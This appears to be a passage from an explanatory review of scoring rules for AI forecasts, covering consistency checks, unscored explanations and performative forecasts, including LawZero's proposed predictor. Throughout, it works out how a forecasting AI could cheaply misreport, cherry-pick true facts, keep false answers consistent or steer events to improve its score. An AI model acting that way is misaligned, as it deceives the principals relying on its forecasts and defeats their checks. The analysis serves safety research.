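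Andrews and Sarkar measured such inconsistency as the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's stated probabilities. This equals the smallest change, on the worst-affected question, that would make all the probabilities consistent. It averaged 0.2 percentage points for the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the worst, Mistral Small 3.2. The average Brier penalties of all 15 models differed far less, ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could make the inconsistency about ten times larger.

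In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, one sentence might imply another, contradict it or do neither. When the researchers asked about each label separately, Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. A pull towards 50% on each yes-or-no question would have this effect. It would also explain why Jev gave "either of the other two labels" about four points too little on average. But a simple pull towards 50% does not explain why Jev's average for "not this label" was almost right. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, erred in the opposite direction, as the probabilities it gave to "yes" as its next word added up to only 0.71.

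In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. When they merged two options into one, the smallest model gave the merged option an average of 11.5 points less than the two had received in total. The shortfall for the largest model was 5.4 points. In one case, the smallest model gave 98% to the correct answer, "upper left", but only 31% to "upper left or bottom right" when that was one of two options. A pull towards equal shares cannot explain the drop to 31%, since it would not take the probability below 50%.

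When Noh and colleagues trained the smallest model on the original questions with the logarithmic score, its accuracy rose from 60.8% to 66.6%, but the average mismatch between its answers to the original and regrouped questions also rose, from 14.8 to 19.3 points. They then trained it on the same questions with the options merged, split and reordered, and derived the target for every version from a single set of probabilities. This reduced the mismatch to 5.8 points without lowering accuracy.

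These results show that a principal can't assume a model answers every version of a question from one set of beliefs. An AI that chooses the version might therefore be choosing among several different "honest" answers. The results do not show that language models share the human bias. Only Andrews and Sarkar asked about future events, and none of the three experiments tested for the bias directly by comparing forecasts of the same future event on lists of different lengths.

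### What the principal can fix in advance

The principal can write the list of outcomes and their definitions itself. The ministry could specify the gauge, the deadline, how many homes have to flood, and what happens if the gauge breaks. The AI then cannot merge outcomes or pick a convenient definition. But the ministry's own list may influence the answers, and any outcome it did not foresee falls under "something else". If the ministry asks the AI to help draft the list, the AI regains some of its influence.

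When no single definition captures what matters, Gil suggests asking about several related measures. The ministry could require forecasts for both the protest and the state of emergency and publish them together. The AI could then no longer choose which of the two figures, 80% or 10%, to report, although a journalist could still report only one.

Another option is to score the finest practical list of outcomes and let readers add up the probabilities of those they care about. The penalty for misreporting then depends heavily on the choice of score. Suppose the AI divides the river's possible peaks into 100 narrow bands and believes each has a 1% chance. To raise the reported probability of the upper 50 bands from 50% to 55%, it reports 1.1% for each of them and 0.9% for each of the others. This raises its expected penalty by 0.0001 under the multi-outcome Brier score, compared with 0.005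 if the list had only two outcomes. Under the logarithmic score, the increase is 0.005 on both lists. The chain rule guarantees that, with this score, splitting outcomes never reduces the expected penalty for misreporting the merged outcomes.

A very detailed list of outcomes has other drawbacks. Human forecasters are likely to overstate the probabilities of many unlikely outcomes if they start by giving every outcome the same probability. The number of outcomes multiplies when a forecast covers several events at once.

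For a numerical quantity, the AI can report a full distribution, from which readers can find the probability of exceeding any threshold. The principal then doesn't have to decide in advance which threshold matters. Similarly, a distribution over dates lets readers find the probability that an event happens by any deadline.

But a full distribution does not make every threshold equally hard to manipulate. Suppose the AI believes the peak is equally likely to be anywhere from 3 to 7 metres, and the ministry acts on the chance that it exceeds 4 metres. The AI can raise that chance from 75% to 80% by moving all the probability between 3.8 and 4 metres to just above 4 metres. Under the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the Brier penalty at every height, this adds only 0.00017 to an expected penalty of 0.667, or about 0.03%. If the ministry had asked only about the 4-metre threshold,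 the same misreport would have raised the expected Brier penalty by 1.3%. The logarithmic score would not penalise the misreport so lightly, and a principal who plots the distribution would also see a suspicious spike just above 4 metres.

The principal can also ask about the same event in several ways and check whether the answers are consistent. Andrews and Sarkar's measure requires no outcomes, so it works even for questions that nobody will ever settle. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* uses a similar check, in which a model's estimates for ever smaller subgroups of a population should add up to its estimate for the whole. Such checks can expose a forecaster whose probabilities depend on the wording, but a consistent forecaster can still be inaccurate. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster that is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. An AI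 that shifts its whole distribution in the direction it prefers and answers every question from the shifted version is also perfectly consistent.

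## Reports with several parts

A strictly proper score makes honesty the AI's best strategy only for the parts of a report that are scored. A minister who asks about the river may get several probabilities, a range for the peak height, a statement of how sure the AI is and a page of explanation. The AI is free to say anything in the parts she doesn't score, and it isn't always obvious which parts those are.

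### Scoring events separately or jointly

Suppose the ministry has one emergency crew for two towns on different rivers, and the AI believes that each town has a 50% chance of flooding this spring. If the two floods are independent, there is a 25% chance that both towns flood. If the same storms would cause both floods, the towns flood together or not at all, so the chance that both flood is 50%. The ministry needs to know which is true before it decides whether to hire another crew, but the forecast for each town is 50% either way.

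If the ministry scores the two forecasts separately, the AI expects a Brier penalty of 0.25 for each town, whatever it believes about how the floods are related. It could claim that the floods are unrelated, knowing that they are not, without changing its score.

The ministry can instead score one forecast over the four joint outcomes: both towns flood, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. An AI that believes the towns flood together should report 50%, 0%, 0% and 50%. To claim that the floods are independent, it would have to report 25% for each outcome, which would lower its expected logarithmic score from −0.693 to −1.386 and raise its expected multi-outcome Brier penalty from 0.50 to 0.75.

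The number of joint outcomes doubles with every added event. Ten towns have 1,024 joint outcomes, twenty have more than a million and thirty have more than a billion. For thirty towns, the ministry could ask only about each town and each pair, which takes 465 numbers, but these don't determine the probabilities for larger groups. If three towns each have a 50% chance of flooding and each pair has a 25% chance of flooding together, the chance that all three flood can still be anything from 0% to 25%.

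The logarithmic score makes long lists more manageable because, unlike the Brier penalty, it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the combination that occurred. The AI can therefore commit in advance to a procedure that gives the probability of any combination on request, instead of writing out a billion numbers. Language models already do this for texts by multiplying the probabilities of the successive pieces.

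### Summaries of a distribution

Principals often want a single number instead of a distribution. Suppose the AI believes the river's peak is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 7 metres. If the penalty is the squared difference between the reported and actual heights, the AI minimises its expected penalty by reporting the mean, 5 metres.

To elicit the 90th percentile, the height that the river has a 10% chance of exceeding, the principal can set a penalty of 0.9 for each metre the peak is above the report and 0.1 for each metre it is below. Per metre, a slight increase in the report lowers the expected penalty by 0.9 times the chance of a higher peak and raises it by 0.1 times the chance of a lower one. These effects balance when the chance of a higher peak is 10%, so the best report is 6.6 metres. If the penalties are the same on both sides, as with absolute error, the best report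 is the median. Absolute error therefore fails for probabilities, because the median of a yes-or-no outcome is normally 0 or 1.

Two percentiles form an interval. For an interval from *l* to *u* that should miss the outcome with probability α, half of it on each side, Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score. Written as a penalty, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

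For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each metre by which the interval misses the outcome adds ten times as much to the penalty as each metre of width. The AI's honest interval, from 3.4 to 6.6 metres, has an expected penalty of 3.6. The expected penalty is 4.0 for a cautious interval from 3 to 7 metres and 4.5 for an overconfident one from 4 to 6 metres.

However, the score determines only the two ends. An AI that honestly reports 3.4 to 6.6 metres might put the chance of a peak above 5 metres anywhere from 10% to 90%. Adding that the river will "probably" stay below 5 metres does not affect its score.

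No score can elicit certain summaries, such as the variance, on their own. If the AI is certain of a 3-metre peak, or certain of a 7-metre peak, the variance is 0. Suppose a score made 0 the best report in both cases. If the AI then thought the two peaks equally likely, each report's expected score would be the average of its scores in the two certain cases, so 0 would still be the best report even though the variance would now be 4.

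By the same reasoning, a score can elicit a summary only if mixing any two distributions with the same value of the summary always gives another distribution with that value. The mean meets this condition, because a mixture of two distributions with a mean of 5 also has a mean of 5. The distributions that share one value of a summary form a level set, so the condition is that every level set is convex. The economist Kent Osband found this condition in the 1980s, and Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008) used it in a general theory of which summaries a score can elicit.

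The principal can still get the variance by asking for the mean height and the mean of the squared height, and scoring each by its squared distance from the observed value. If the AI thinks peaks of 3 and 7 metres are equally likely, it reports 5 and 29, and the variance is 29 − 5², or 4.

A more useful example is the expected shortfall, which here is the average peak in the worst tenth of cases. For the AI that believes in an even spread between 3 and 7 metres, it is 6.8 metres. Gneiting (2011) showed that the expected shortfall has level sets that are not convex, so it cannot be elicited alone. But Fissler and Ziegel (2016) proved that a score can elicit it together with the percentile where the tail begins. In one such score, the AI reports a 90th percentile *q* and an expected shortfall *e*. Once the river has peaked at height *y*, the principal calculates

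z = q + 10 × (the distance by which y exceeds q, or zero)

and charges ln(e) + z/e. The average of *z* is 6.8 if *q* is the honest 6.6, and higher for any other *q*. For example, it is 7.25 if *q* is 6. Whatever *q* is, the best *e* equals the average of *z*, and the resulting penalty is lowest when that average is lowest. The AI therefore does best to report both numbers honestly.

For a single number that varies continuously with the distribution, convex level sets are also sufficient under mild conditions. The mode, or most likely value, has convex level sets but doesn't always vary continuously, and Claudio Heinrich proved in 2014 that no score elicits it for continuous distributions in general. Suppose the most likely peak is 4 metres, and under some bounded score a report of 4 has a clearly better expected score than a report of 6. The AI then learns of a one in a million chance that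 a lock gate will hold the river extremely close to 6 metres. This can make 6 metres the mode, because that probability is concentrated in such a small range. But a one in a million chance barely changes any report's expected score, so reporting 4 is still better than reporting 6. With a short list of possible outcomes this doesn't happen, and rewarding the AI for naming the outcome that occurs elicits the most likely one.

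### How sure the forecaster is of its probability

Two forecasters can both give a flood a 50% chance for different reasons. One has studied hundreds of similar springs, half of which brought floods. The other knows that the flood depends entirely on whether an upstream gate is open, but has no idea whether it is. A minister who could wait a day would benefit from having someone check the gate. A forecaster could tell her this by reporting a distribution over probabilities. The first forecaster would put all its weight on 50%, while the second would put half on 0% and half on 100%.

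Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, concluded that there seems to be no strictly proper score for such reports. The forecaster's expected score is an average over the probabilities it considers possible, and only their mean affects this average. Both forecasters in the example have a mean of 50%, so any given report has the same expected score for both. If one of them had a unique best report, it would also be the other's.

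Some scores push forecasters towards a particular answer. Suppose the principal averages the Brier penalty over all the probabilities in the report. A forecaster that puts half its weight on 0% and half on 100% gets a penalty of 0.50, while one that puts all its weight on 50% gets 0.25. The forecaster that is unsure about the gate therefore does best to claim it is sure of 50%. Developers of such systems have added a second penalty for reports that are far from an even spread over all probabilities, but the spread the system learns to report then depends on how heavily they weight this penalty.

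Bengio and colleagues want their proposed guardrail to use a stricter threshold when it is unsure of its estimate that an action is harmful. Scoring the guardrail on outcomes cannot make it report that uncertainty honestly. They plan to get the uncertainty from the system's competing theories and from standard methods of estimating a network's errors. This fits the conclusion of Bengs and colleagues that learning this kind of uncertainty has to start from prior beliefs, which then influence the uncertainty the system reports.

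Observing each case more than once partly solves this problem. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, consider a system that gives a 50% probability that an X-ray shows a bone that needs a cast. Either the scans are ambiguous, or half clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it isn't, but the system can't tell them apart. One doctor's opinion per scan gives an even split in both situations. But if two doctors judge each scan independently, ambiguous scans produce all four combinations of opinions equally often, while clear scans produce only agreement. As with the two towns, the joint outcomes distinguish the two situations. Two opinions per scan are enough to determine the variance of the underlying probabilities, and more opinions reveal more of their distribution.

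Ahdritz and colleagues point out that this is impossible for outcomes that occur only once, such as a patient's recovery or a flood this spring. Later work has not removed this limit. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) again uses two labels for each case. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a check that needs only one label per case. Among cases with the same reported distribution, the frequency of the event should equal the mean of that distribution. But a forecaster can pass this check with any spread, as long as the mean is right.

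### Conditions that never occur

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance that homes flood if the upstream dam fails. The principal can score it only if the dam does fail. (If the principal uses such forecasts to choose an action, the forecasts also influence which condition occurs, a problem that comes up again with competing forecasters.) If the dam cannot fail, misstating the conditional probability does not change the AI's expected penalty. If the dam has a 1% chance of failing, misstating that probability by 30 percentage points adds 0.01 × 0.3², or 0.0009, to the AI's expected Brier penalty.

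The conditional probability is the chance that the dam fails and homes flood, divided by the chance that the dam fails. If the dam cannot fail, this is zero divided by zero, the case where Bengio and colleagues' system would have more than one valid answer. They suggest that the guardrail refuse questions whose premise is impossible, and also those whose premise has a probability below some small threshold, especially if harm could result. The guardrail could pass difficult cases to people.

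This remedy works when the condition's probability is exactly zero, but the incentive to be honest weakens gradually as the condition becomes less likely. Under the Brier score, if a condition has a 1% chance of occurring, a 50-point misreport on a question that depends on it carries the same expected penalty as a five-point misreport on an ordinary question. A threshold of 1% would exclude many questions about rare disasters, which matter most for a guardrail. A threshold of one in a million would keep most of them, but at that probability the expected penalty for a 50-point misreport is only 0.00000025.

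The AI can also influence which questions pass the threshold if it estimates the probability of the premise. With a threshold of 1%, an AI that believes the premise has a 0.9% chance of being true can report 1.1% instead, which adds 0.000004 to its expected penalty.

Some conditions with zero probability are also reasonable. If the river's peak can be any height between 3 and 7 metres, the chance that it is exactly 5 metres is zero, but the minister may still want to know how likely homes are to flood at that height. She can avoid a refusal by asking about peaks between 4.95 and 5.05 metres, a range with a 2.5% chance.

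The remedy conflicts with another safeguard proposed by Bengio and colleagues, which is to ask for probabilities on the assumption that the AI's answer has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. If nobody ever deletes the answers, the assumption is always false, and the guardrail should refuse the question. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the answer is undefined if the assumption contradicts the training data. To manage this risk, they suggest having a second copy of the AI judge whether revealing the answer would cause harm. This could prevent a harmful answer from being revealed, but more than one answer would still be valid.

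### Explanations that nobody scores

When the principal scores only the final number, the AI can choose which facts to mention. Suppose it honestly reports a 46% chance of a flood. It could explain that the soil is saturated and the levee is old, or that engineers have reinforced the levee and the reservoir is half empty. All of these facts may be true, and the AI's score is the same whichever it mentions. But 46% is close to the minister's threshold for building the barrier, so the AI's choice of facts might change her decision.

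Bengio and colleagues want their system to give coherent explanations, and would measure coherence by the joint probability of the statements in them. Users could ask the system to justify each statement in more detail, which should help expose false or contradictory explanations. But a one-sided selection of true facts can also be coherent, and the minister won't ask about a reservoir that the AI never mentioned.

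To score an explanation, the principal needs something to compare it with. *ElicitationGPT* (2024), by Wu and Hartline, uses a language model to compare a text with a reference text, for example a student's review of a classmate's work with the instructor's. The model turns the comparison into numbers that a proper score can rate. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) also reduces text to numbers, but searches the proper scores for the one that best matches human judgement. In both cases, the proper score's guarantee applies to the text only if the language model reads it correctly.

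A method of scoring text can agree well with human ratings and still be gamed. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested scoring methods on seven sets of reviews, summaries and answers. They damaged the texts, for instance by deleting every other sentence, which should lower the score. They also tried to raise the score without adding information, by appending filler sentences or making every claim more extreme. Language models acting as judges agreed best with human ratings, but these tricks could raise the scores they gave.

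Scores based on mutual information were harder to fool. They measure how much a text reveals about a reference, an independent text on the same subject. Rewriting a text without adding information can't increase its true mutual information with the reference. The most robust score in the tests splits the reference into single statements and uses a language model to check whether the text supports each one. It then does the same with a reference on an unrelated subject and counts that support against the text, so generic remarks add little to the score.

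The score is still only an estimate of mutual information. If the estimate is always within ε of the true value, a manipulation can gain up to 2ε, and Xu and colleagues warn that the error may be large for manipulated texts. Mutual information doesn't guarantee honesty either, since a reviewer who always wrote the opposite of what they thought would reveal just as much to someone who knew the habit. Checking whether the text supports each statement should catch this.

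A suitable reference text is hard to find for forecasts, because nobody can write the correct explanation of a flood before it happens. The ministry could use an inquiry's report written afterwards or another forecaster's explanation, but the AI would then score best by mentioning whatever it expects the other author to mention. It would have little reason to point out a danger that everyone else had overlooked.

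The AI may also influence the judge. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that a paid report may influence the principal's decision but must not determine the verdict used to score it. Suppose the report can shift the probabilities of the judge's verdicts by at most ε, and a different verdict changes the payment by at most *L*. Della Penna proves that the advantage of honesty then shrinks by at most 2Lε, and that this bound can be reached. If *L* is 1 and ε is 1%, the reduction can be as large as 0.02, eight times the expected loss from a five-percentage-point misreport under the Brier score. Raising the payments does not help, because *L* rises with them. Della Penna therefore recommends basing each adviser's payment on evidence that its report cannot affect, such as a hidden test or a later audit.

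### Checking the parts against each other

The rules of probability connect the parts of a report, so the principal can use the parts it can score to check the parts it can't. If the AI gives the dam a 1% chance of failing and a 0.2% chance of failing and flooding homes, it should forecast a 20% chance that homes flood if the dam fails.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned ten such rules into automatic tests. They asked the related questions separately and, as Andrews and Sarkar later did, measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee. A model failed a test if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. They compared the size of the violations with the models' Brier penalties on questions with known answers, taken from forecasting platforms or generated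 from news articles. The table shows four of the rules, with failure rates for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

| Rule | Correlation with Brier penalty (platforms) | Correlation with Brier penalty (news) | o1-mini failures (platforms) | o1-mini failures (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
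| "A and B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
| A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |

Models that broke the rule for conditional forecasts more badly were clearly less accurate. Such tests could therefore help judge forecasts that nobody can score yet, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 tests for questions that settle by 2028. But they tested only a limited selection of models, and part of the correlation may exist because stronger models do better in general. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier penalties, at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

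Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they fit together. The adjusted answers were more consistent under the rules used to adjust them, but they were not reliably more consistent under other rules or more accurate. Even a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the consistency tests for opposite and reworded questions, though it fails the one for conditional forecasts.

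An AI with an outside interest can also adjust its other answers to match a false one. Suppose it believes that the dam has a 1% chance of failing and that homes have a 20% chance of flooding if it does, but it wants to report 50% for the flooding. To stay consistent, it only has to raise its forecast that the dam fails and homes flood from 0.2% to 0.5%. This adds 0.000009 to its expected Brier penalty, or lowers its expected logarithmic score by 0.0012. If the dam cannot fail, it doesn't have to adjust anything, because both sides of the product rule are zero whatever chance of flooding it reports.

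## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose an AI publishes the probability that petrol stations in a city will run dry this week. Drivers who read a high number fill their tanks early, which makes a shortage more likely. The proof that honesty is best does not cover this case, because the probability *p* now depends on the report *r*. Let it be

p(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r.

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of the event it describes. Suppose that if the AI reports 30%, the probability becomes 45%, so the report is wrong once people have read it. If the AI reports 60%, the probability becomes 60%. That report is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after its own effect on the event. It is the only fixed point in this example, so the honest answer is 60%. The table splits the expected Brier penalty into the event's inherent uncertainty,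 p(1 − p), and the squared gap between the report and p, where p is the probability after publication.

| Report | Resulting probability | Inherent uncertainty | Squared gap | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.2100 | 0.0900 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 45% | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.2100 | 0.0100 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.1600 | 0.0400 | 0.20 |

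The expected penalty is 0.3 − 0.1r, so it keeps falling as the report r rises. An AI that cares only about its score, and not about petrol, therefore announces that a shortage is certain. The announcement raises the chance of a shortage from 60% to 80%, so the forecast of 100% is 20 points too high.

### Why a proper score rewards influence

Proper scoring rules generally give higher expected scores when outcomes are more predictable. This is harmless if the forecaster cannot affect the event, because the uncertainty is then the same whatever the forecaster reports. A forecaster with influence can reduce that uncertainty by pushing the event's probability towards 0 or 100%.

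For any smooth strictly proper score with curve G, a small increase in the report changes the expected score at the rate

G″(r)(p(r) − r) + p′(r)G′(r),

where p′(r) is the strength of the influence, here 0.5. The first term is the usual pull towards honesty, and it is zero at the fixed point. The second term is the reward for influence. Under the Brier score G′(r) is 2r − 1, so at 60% the second term is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, and nothing offsets it. As with an outside interest, a first small exaggeration costs almost nothing, so even a weak incentive moves the report.

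The forecaster may also understate. Suppose the city sends extra tankers when the forecast is high, so that p(r) = 0.9 − 0.5r. The fixed point is again 60%, but the AI scores best by reporting 57.5%. The city then sends fewer tankers, and the chance of a shortage rises to 61.25%, which makes the event slightly more predictable.

The size of the misreport depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the AI in the original example would not report 100%, because that report carries a 20% chance of an infinite penalty. Its best report is about 82%, and the resulting probability is about 71%.

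### How far the best report can be from the truth

Choosing another score cannot solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score and every report that rules out no outcome, some form of influence makes that report the only fixed point but not the best report. Their proof starts from a world where every forecast fulfils itself, so the forecaster picks one that makes the event more predictable. If the influence is slightly weaker, only one report is correct, but the one the forecaster picked still scores better. For example, if a report of r makes the event's probability p(r) = 0.03 + 0.95r, the only fixed point is 60%, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. A report of 100% makes the probability 98% and has an expected penalty of 0.02.

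Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the influence is smooth and drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

The stronger the influence, the further the best report can be from the true probability. Their bound for a yes-or-no question under the Brier score limits this gap to the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. If each percentage point in the report moves the probability by a tenth of a point, the report is off by at most five points. The error reaches five points when, for example, the fixed point is 94.4%: the AI reports 100% and the true probability is 95%. Forecasts are therefore fairly accurate when the influence is weak, although a five-point error can be enough to decide whether a ministry builds a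 barrier.

A principal can shrink the gap further with an unusual score. Unless the best report is 0 or 100%, the gap there equals p′(r)G′(r)/G″(r), so the principal wants the curve's slope to be small relative to its curvature everywhere. This is true if the slope grows exponentially. With G′(r) = e^(50r), the AI in the petrol example reports 62%, and the true probability is 61%.

The score that achieves this accuracy penalizes a small misreport at a belief of 67% about 4,900 times as much as the same misreport at 50%. An AI trained on it might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee penalizes misreports very unevenly, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The forecaster also still prefers the highest or lowest fixed point when there are several. For Heitzig's startup,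 where announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 makes the announced number correct, the exponential score would lead the oracle to announce about 0.9.

With three or more outcomes, even this remedy fails. If the principal knows only a limit on the strength of the influence, no proper score can guarantee an error below a certain level. When the influence is weak, that level is roughly proportional to its strength.

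To see how large errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear influences on events with five outcomes and computed the best report under a version of the Brier score. They stopped 52 calculations that took more than two minutes, leaving 948 cases. The average inaccuracy, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true distributions, was 0.100. Moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces an error of about this size. The middle half of the cases had inaccuracies between 0.042 and 0.138. The strength of the influence was only loosely correlated with the error (0.31). Because the influences were random, the averages are weak evidence of how inaccurate forecasts of real bank runs or elections would be.

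### Penalties for misreporting

A principal might punish dishonest reports directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a forecaster that receives a proper score but also risks failing an audit. The risk grows with the distance between its report and the event's probability before the forecast. In Chan's first model, the forecast moves that probability towards the reported value. The petrol example fits this model if the original probability is 60% and the forecast moves it halfway there.

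If the expected fine is *k* times the squared gap between the report and 60%, the AI's best report is 60% plus 5/*k* percentage points, capped at 100%. It reports 65% when *k* is 1 and 61% when *k* is 5. No finite fine makes it report exactly 60%, because the fine, like the score, barely changes for small departures from the honest report. Chan proves that this holds for every strictly proper score unless the original probability is 0, 50% or 100%. To remove the reward for influence, he therefore suggests paying a constant amount and relying on the audit alone.

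However, an auditor who can tell how far a report is from the original probability must already know a good deal about that probability. Chan acknowledges this, and also that it is unclear how to penalize an AI for failing an audit.

The audit may also enforce the wrong answer. In Chan's second model, a confident election forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. If the favourite starts with a 90% chance of winning, publishing that forecast lowers the chance to about 64%. The fixed point, where the published forecast matches the resulting chance, is about 78%, but an AI that reported 78% would risk a fine.

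### Conditioning on what carries the influence

Some performative questions have no correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified pandemic in which a forecast above 50% for "many infections" makes the government impose social distancing, which keeps infections low. If the forecast is lower, the government does not impose distancing and many people are infected.

They propose asking for a forecast conditional on whatever carries the forecast's effect to the outcome, which here is the government's decision. The forecaster can say that many infections are certain without distancing and will not happen with it, and both statements stay true whatever anyone announces. Boeken and colleagues prove that when we know only which variables affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the condition blocks every path from forecast to outcome. Conditioning on the government's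 decision would not be enough if the forecast also frightened citizens into staying at home without being told to.

Even when a correct forecast exists, reporting it may not earn the best score. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores still fail under broad conditions, because the forecaster can steer events towards circumstances in which the outcome is easier to predict. Principals who ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take face the same problem. One response is to use zero-sum scoring for competing forecasters.

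Another response is to stop rewarding predictability. Boeken and colleagues suggest estimating the inherent uncertainty from the outcomes and subtracting it from the penalty, so that on average only the squared gap between the report and the true probability remains. This takes at least two outcomes. Suppose two cities read the same forecast and have the same chance of a petrol shortage, independently of each other. The penalty is then the product of the two errors, where each error is the report minus the outcome. If the AI reports 100%, each city has a 20% chance of avoiding a shortage. The product is 1 when both avoid one and 0 otherwise, so the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If the AI reports 60%, the chance of a shortage is also 60%. The product is 0.16 when both cities have a shortage, −0.24 when one does and 0.36 when neither does, which averages exactly zero. The honest report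 therefore has the lowest expected penalty.

This works for events that repeat under the same forecast, but a flood this spring will happen only once. It also gives the forecaster discretion again when there are several fixed points, because they all have an expected penalty of zero. The startup's oracle could choose any of its three answers without changing its expected score.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

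Armstrong and O'Rorke instead proposed giving the oracle a proper score only when nobody reads its answer. A random device sometimes erases the answer before anyone sees it. When people do read the answer, the oracle's reward does not depend on what it said, so an oracle that cares only about this reward has no reason to influence its readers.

The resulting answer describes a world without the forecast. Suppose the chance of a petrol shortage is 40% if nobody publishes anything. The oracle's best report is 40%, but publishing that number raises the chance to 50%, so the published forecast is ten points too low. This error matters less when the forecast is a warning. In the pandemic example, the oracle would report that many infections are certain, which is what the government needs to know to prevent them.

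Scoring forecasts this way sometimes leaves the city without one. If the device erases only one answer in a hundred, this rarely happens, but an oracle with an outside interest then loses little by misreporting. A five-point misreport worsens its expected Brier score by 0.000025. The method also relies on the oracle optimizing only its score on the current question. If it also optimized later scores, it could use the answers people read to make future events more predictable.

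Turtel and colleagues trained on questions that were already settled, which removes the forecast's influence on the outcome without that drawback. But such training doesn't determine what the AI will report once people act on its forecasts. It could reasonably extend what it learned by reporting either 40%, which leaves out the forecast's effect, or 60%, which accounts for it.

### Learning as if the outcomes were fixed

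A forecaster can also learn from published forecasts without being rewarded for influencing outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues examine procedures that treat the latest distribution of outcomes as fixed while adjusting the report to it. Suppose the AI starts by reporting 100% every week and sees shortages in 80% of weeks. It changes its report to 80%, sees shortages in 70% of weeks, and changes its report to 70%. Each round halves the distance to 60%, so the reports converge to 60%. A training procedure that tried out different published forecasts and kept the one with the best score would instead end up at 100%.

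These procedures can only settle at fixed points, because any other report leads to outcomes that make the procedure change it. But they may never settle. In the pandemic example, an AI that reported 100% would see few infections and switch to 0%, then see many and switch back. Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts avoid this if the condition blocks all of the forecast's influence on the outcome, since retraining then doesn't change the probabilities of a model that has already learned the right ones.

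Even when the process settles, it may settle at a bad fixed point. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether depositors will all try to withdraw their money from a bank, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. An AI that maximised its expected Brier score would report 100%, making a run about 95% likely. Repeated updating leads to 10% from any starting point below 60% and to 90% from any above it. The difference between an initial forecast of 59% and one of 61% could therefore decide whether the bank probably survives. Repeated updating removes the discretion that worries safety researchers, because the AI does not choose between these outcomes for its own ends, but nobody else chooses the better outcome.

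### LawZero's consequence-invariant training

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues require LawZero's predictor to be trained by a consequence-invariant process, in which nothing rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of deploying it. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and later events can enter only as ordinary data for a later training run. The rule also forbids a laboratory from deploying several versions and keeping the one with the best record on live questions, though people might not think of that as training. That version might have the best record because its answers made events easier to predict.

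The predictor must still be able to forecast its own influence. In the petrol example, one could query it for the probability of a shortage if the system announces 30%, if it announces 60%, and so on. It should give 45% for the first and 60% for the second. A separate program then searches for an announcement that equals the probability predicted to follow from it. If there are several, the program chooses by explicit criteria that people can inspect, such as which is safer. If there are none, it can choose the announcement closest to its predicted result.

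This seems the most promising way to deal with multiple fixed points, because it takes the choice away from the predictor without leaving it to chance. But the result depends on the accuracy of the predictor's estimates. If the predictor puts every probability in the petrol example two points too high, the apparent fixed point moves from 60% to 64%. Such errors grow more when the forecast influences the outcome more strongly.

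Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally. The definition swaps possible futures that were equally probable at the outset, leaves the past unchanged, and requires training to treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and announcing any probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right makes that probability correct. A predictor could therefore steer the marker while making only correct forecasts. If a predictor with the required symmetry gives 60% when the marker is five steps left of the centre, it must give 40% when the marker is five steps right. It can't steer the marker towards a point on the right from both sides, but it could still steer the marker towards the centre. Bengio and colleagues note that the property is hard to test by observing a system's behaviour.

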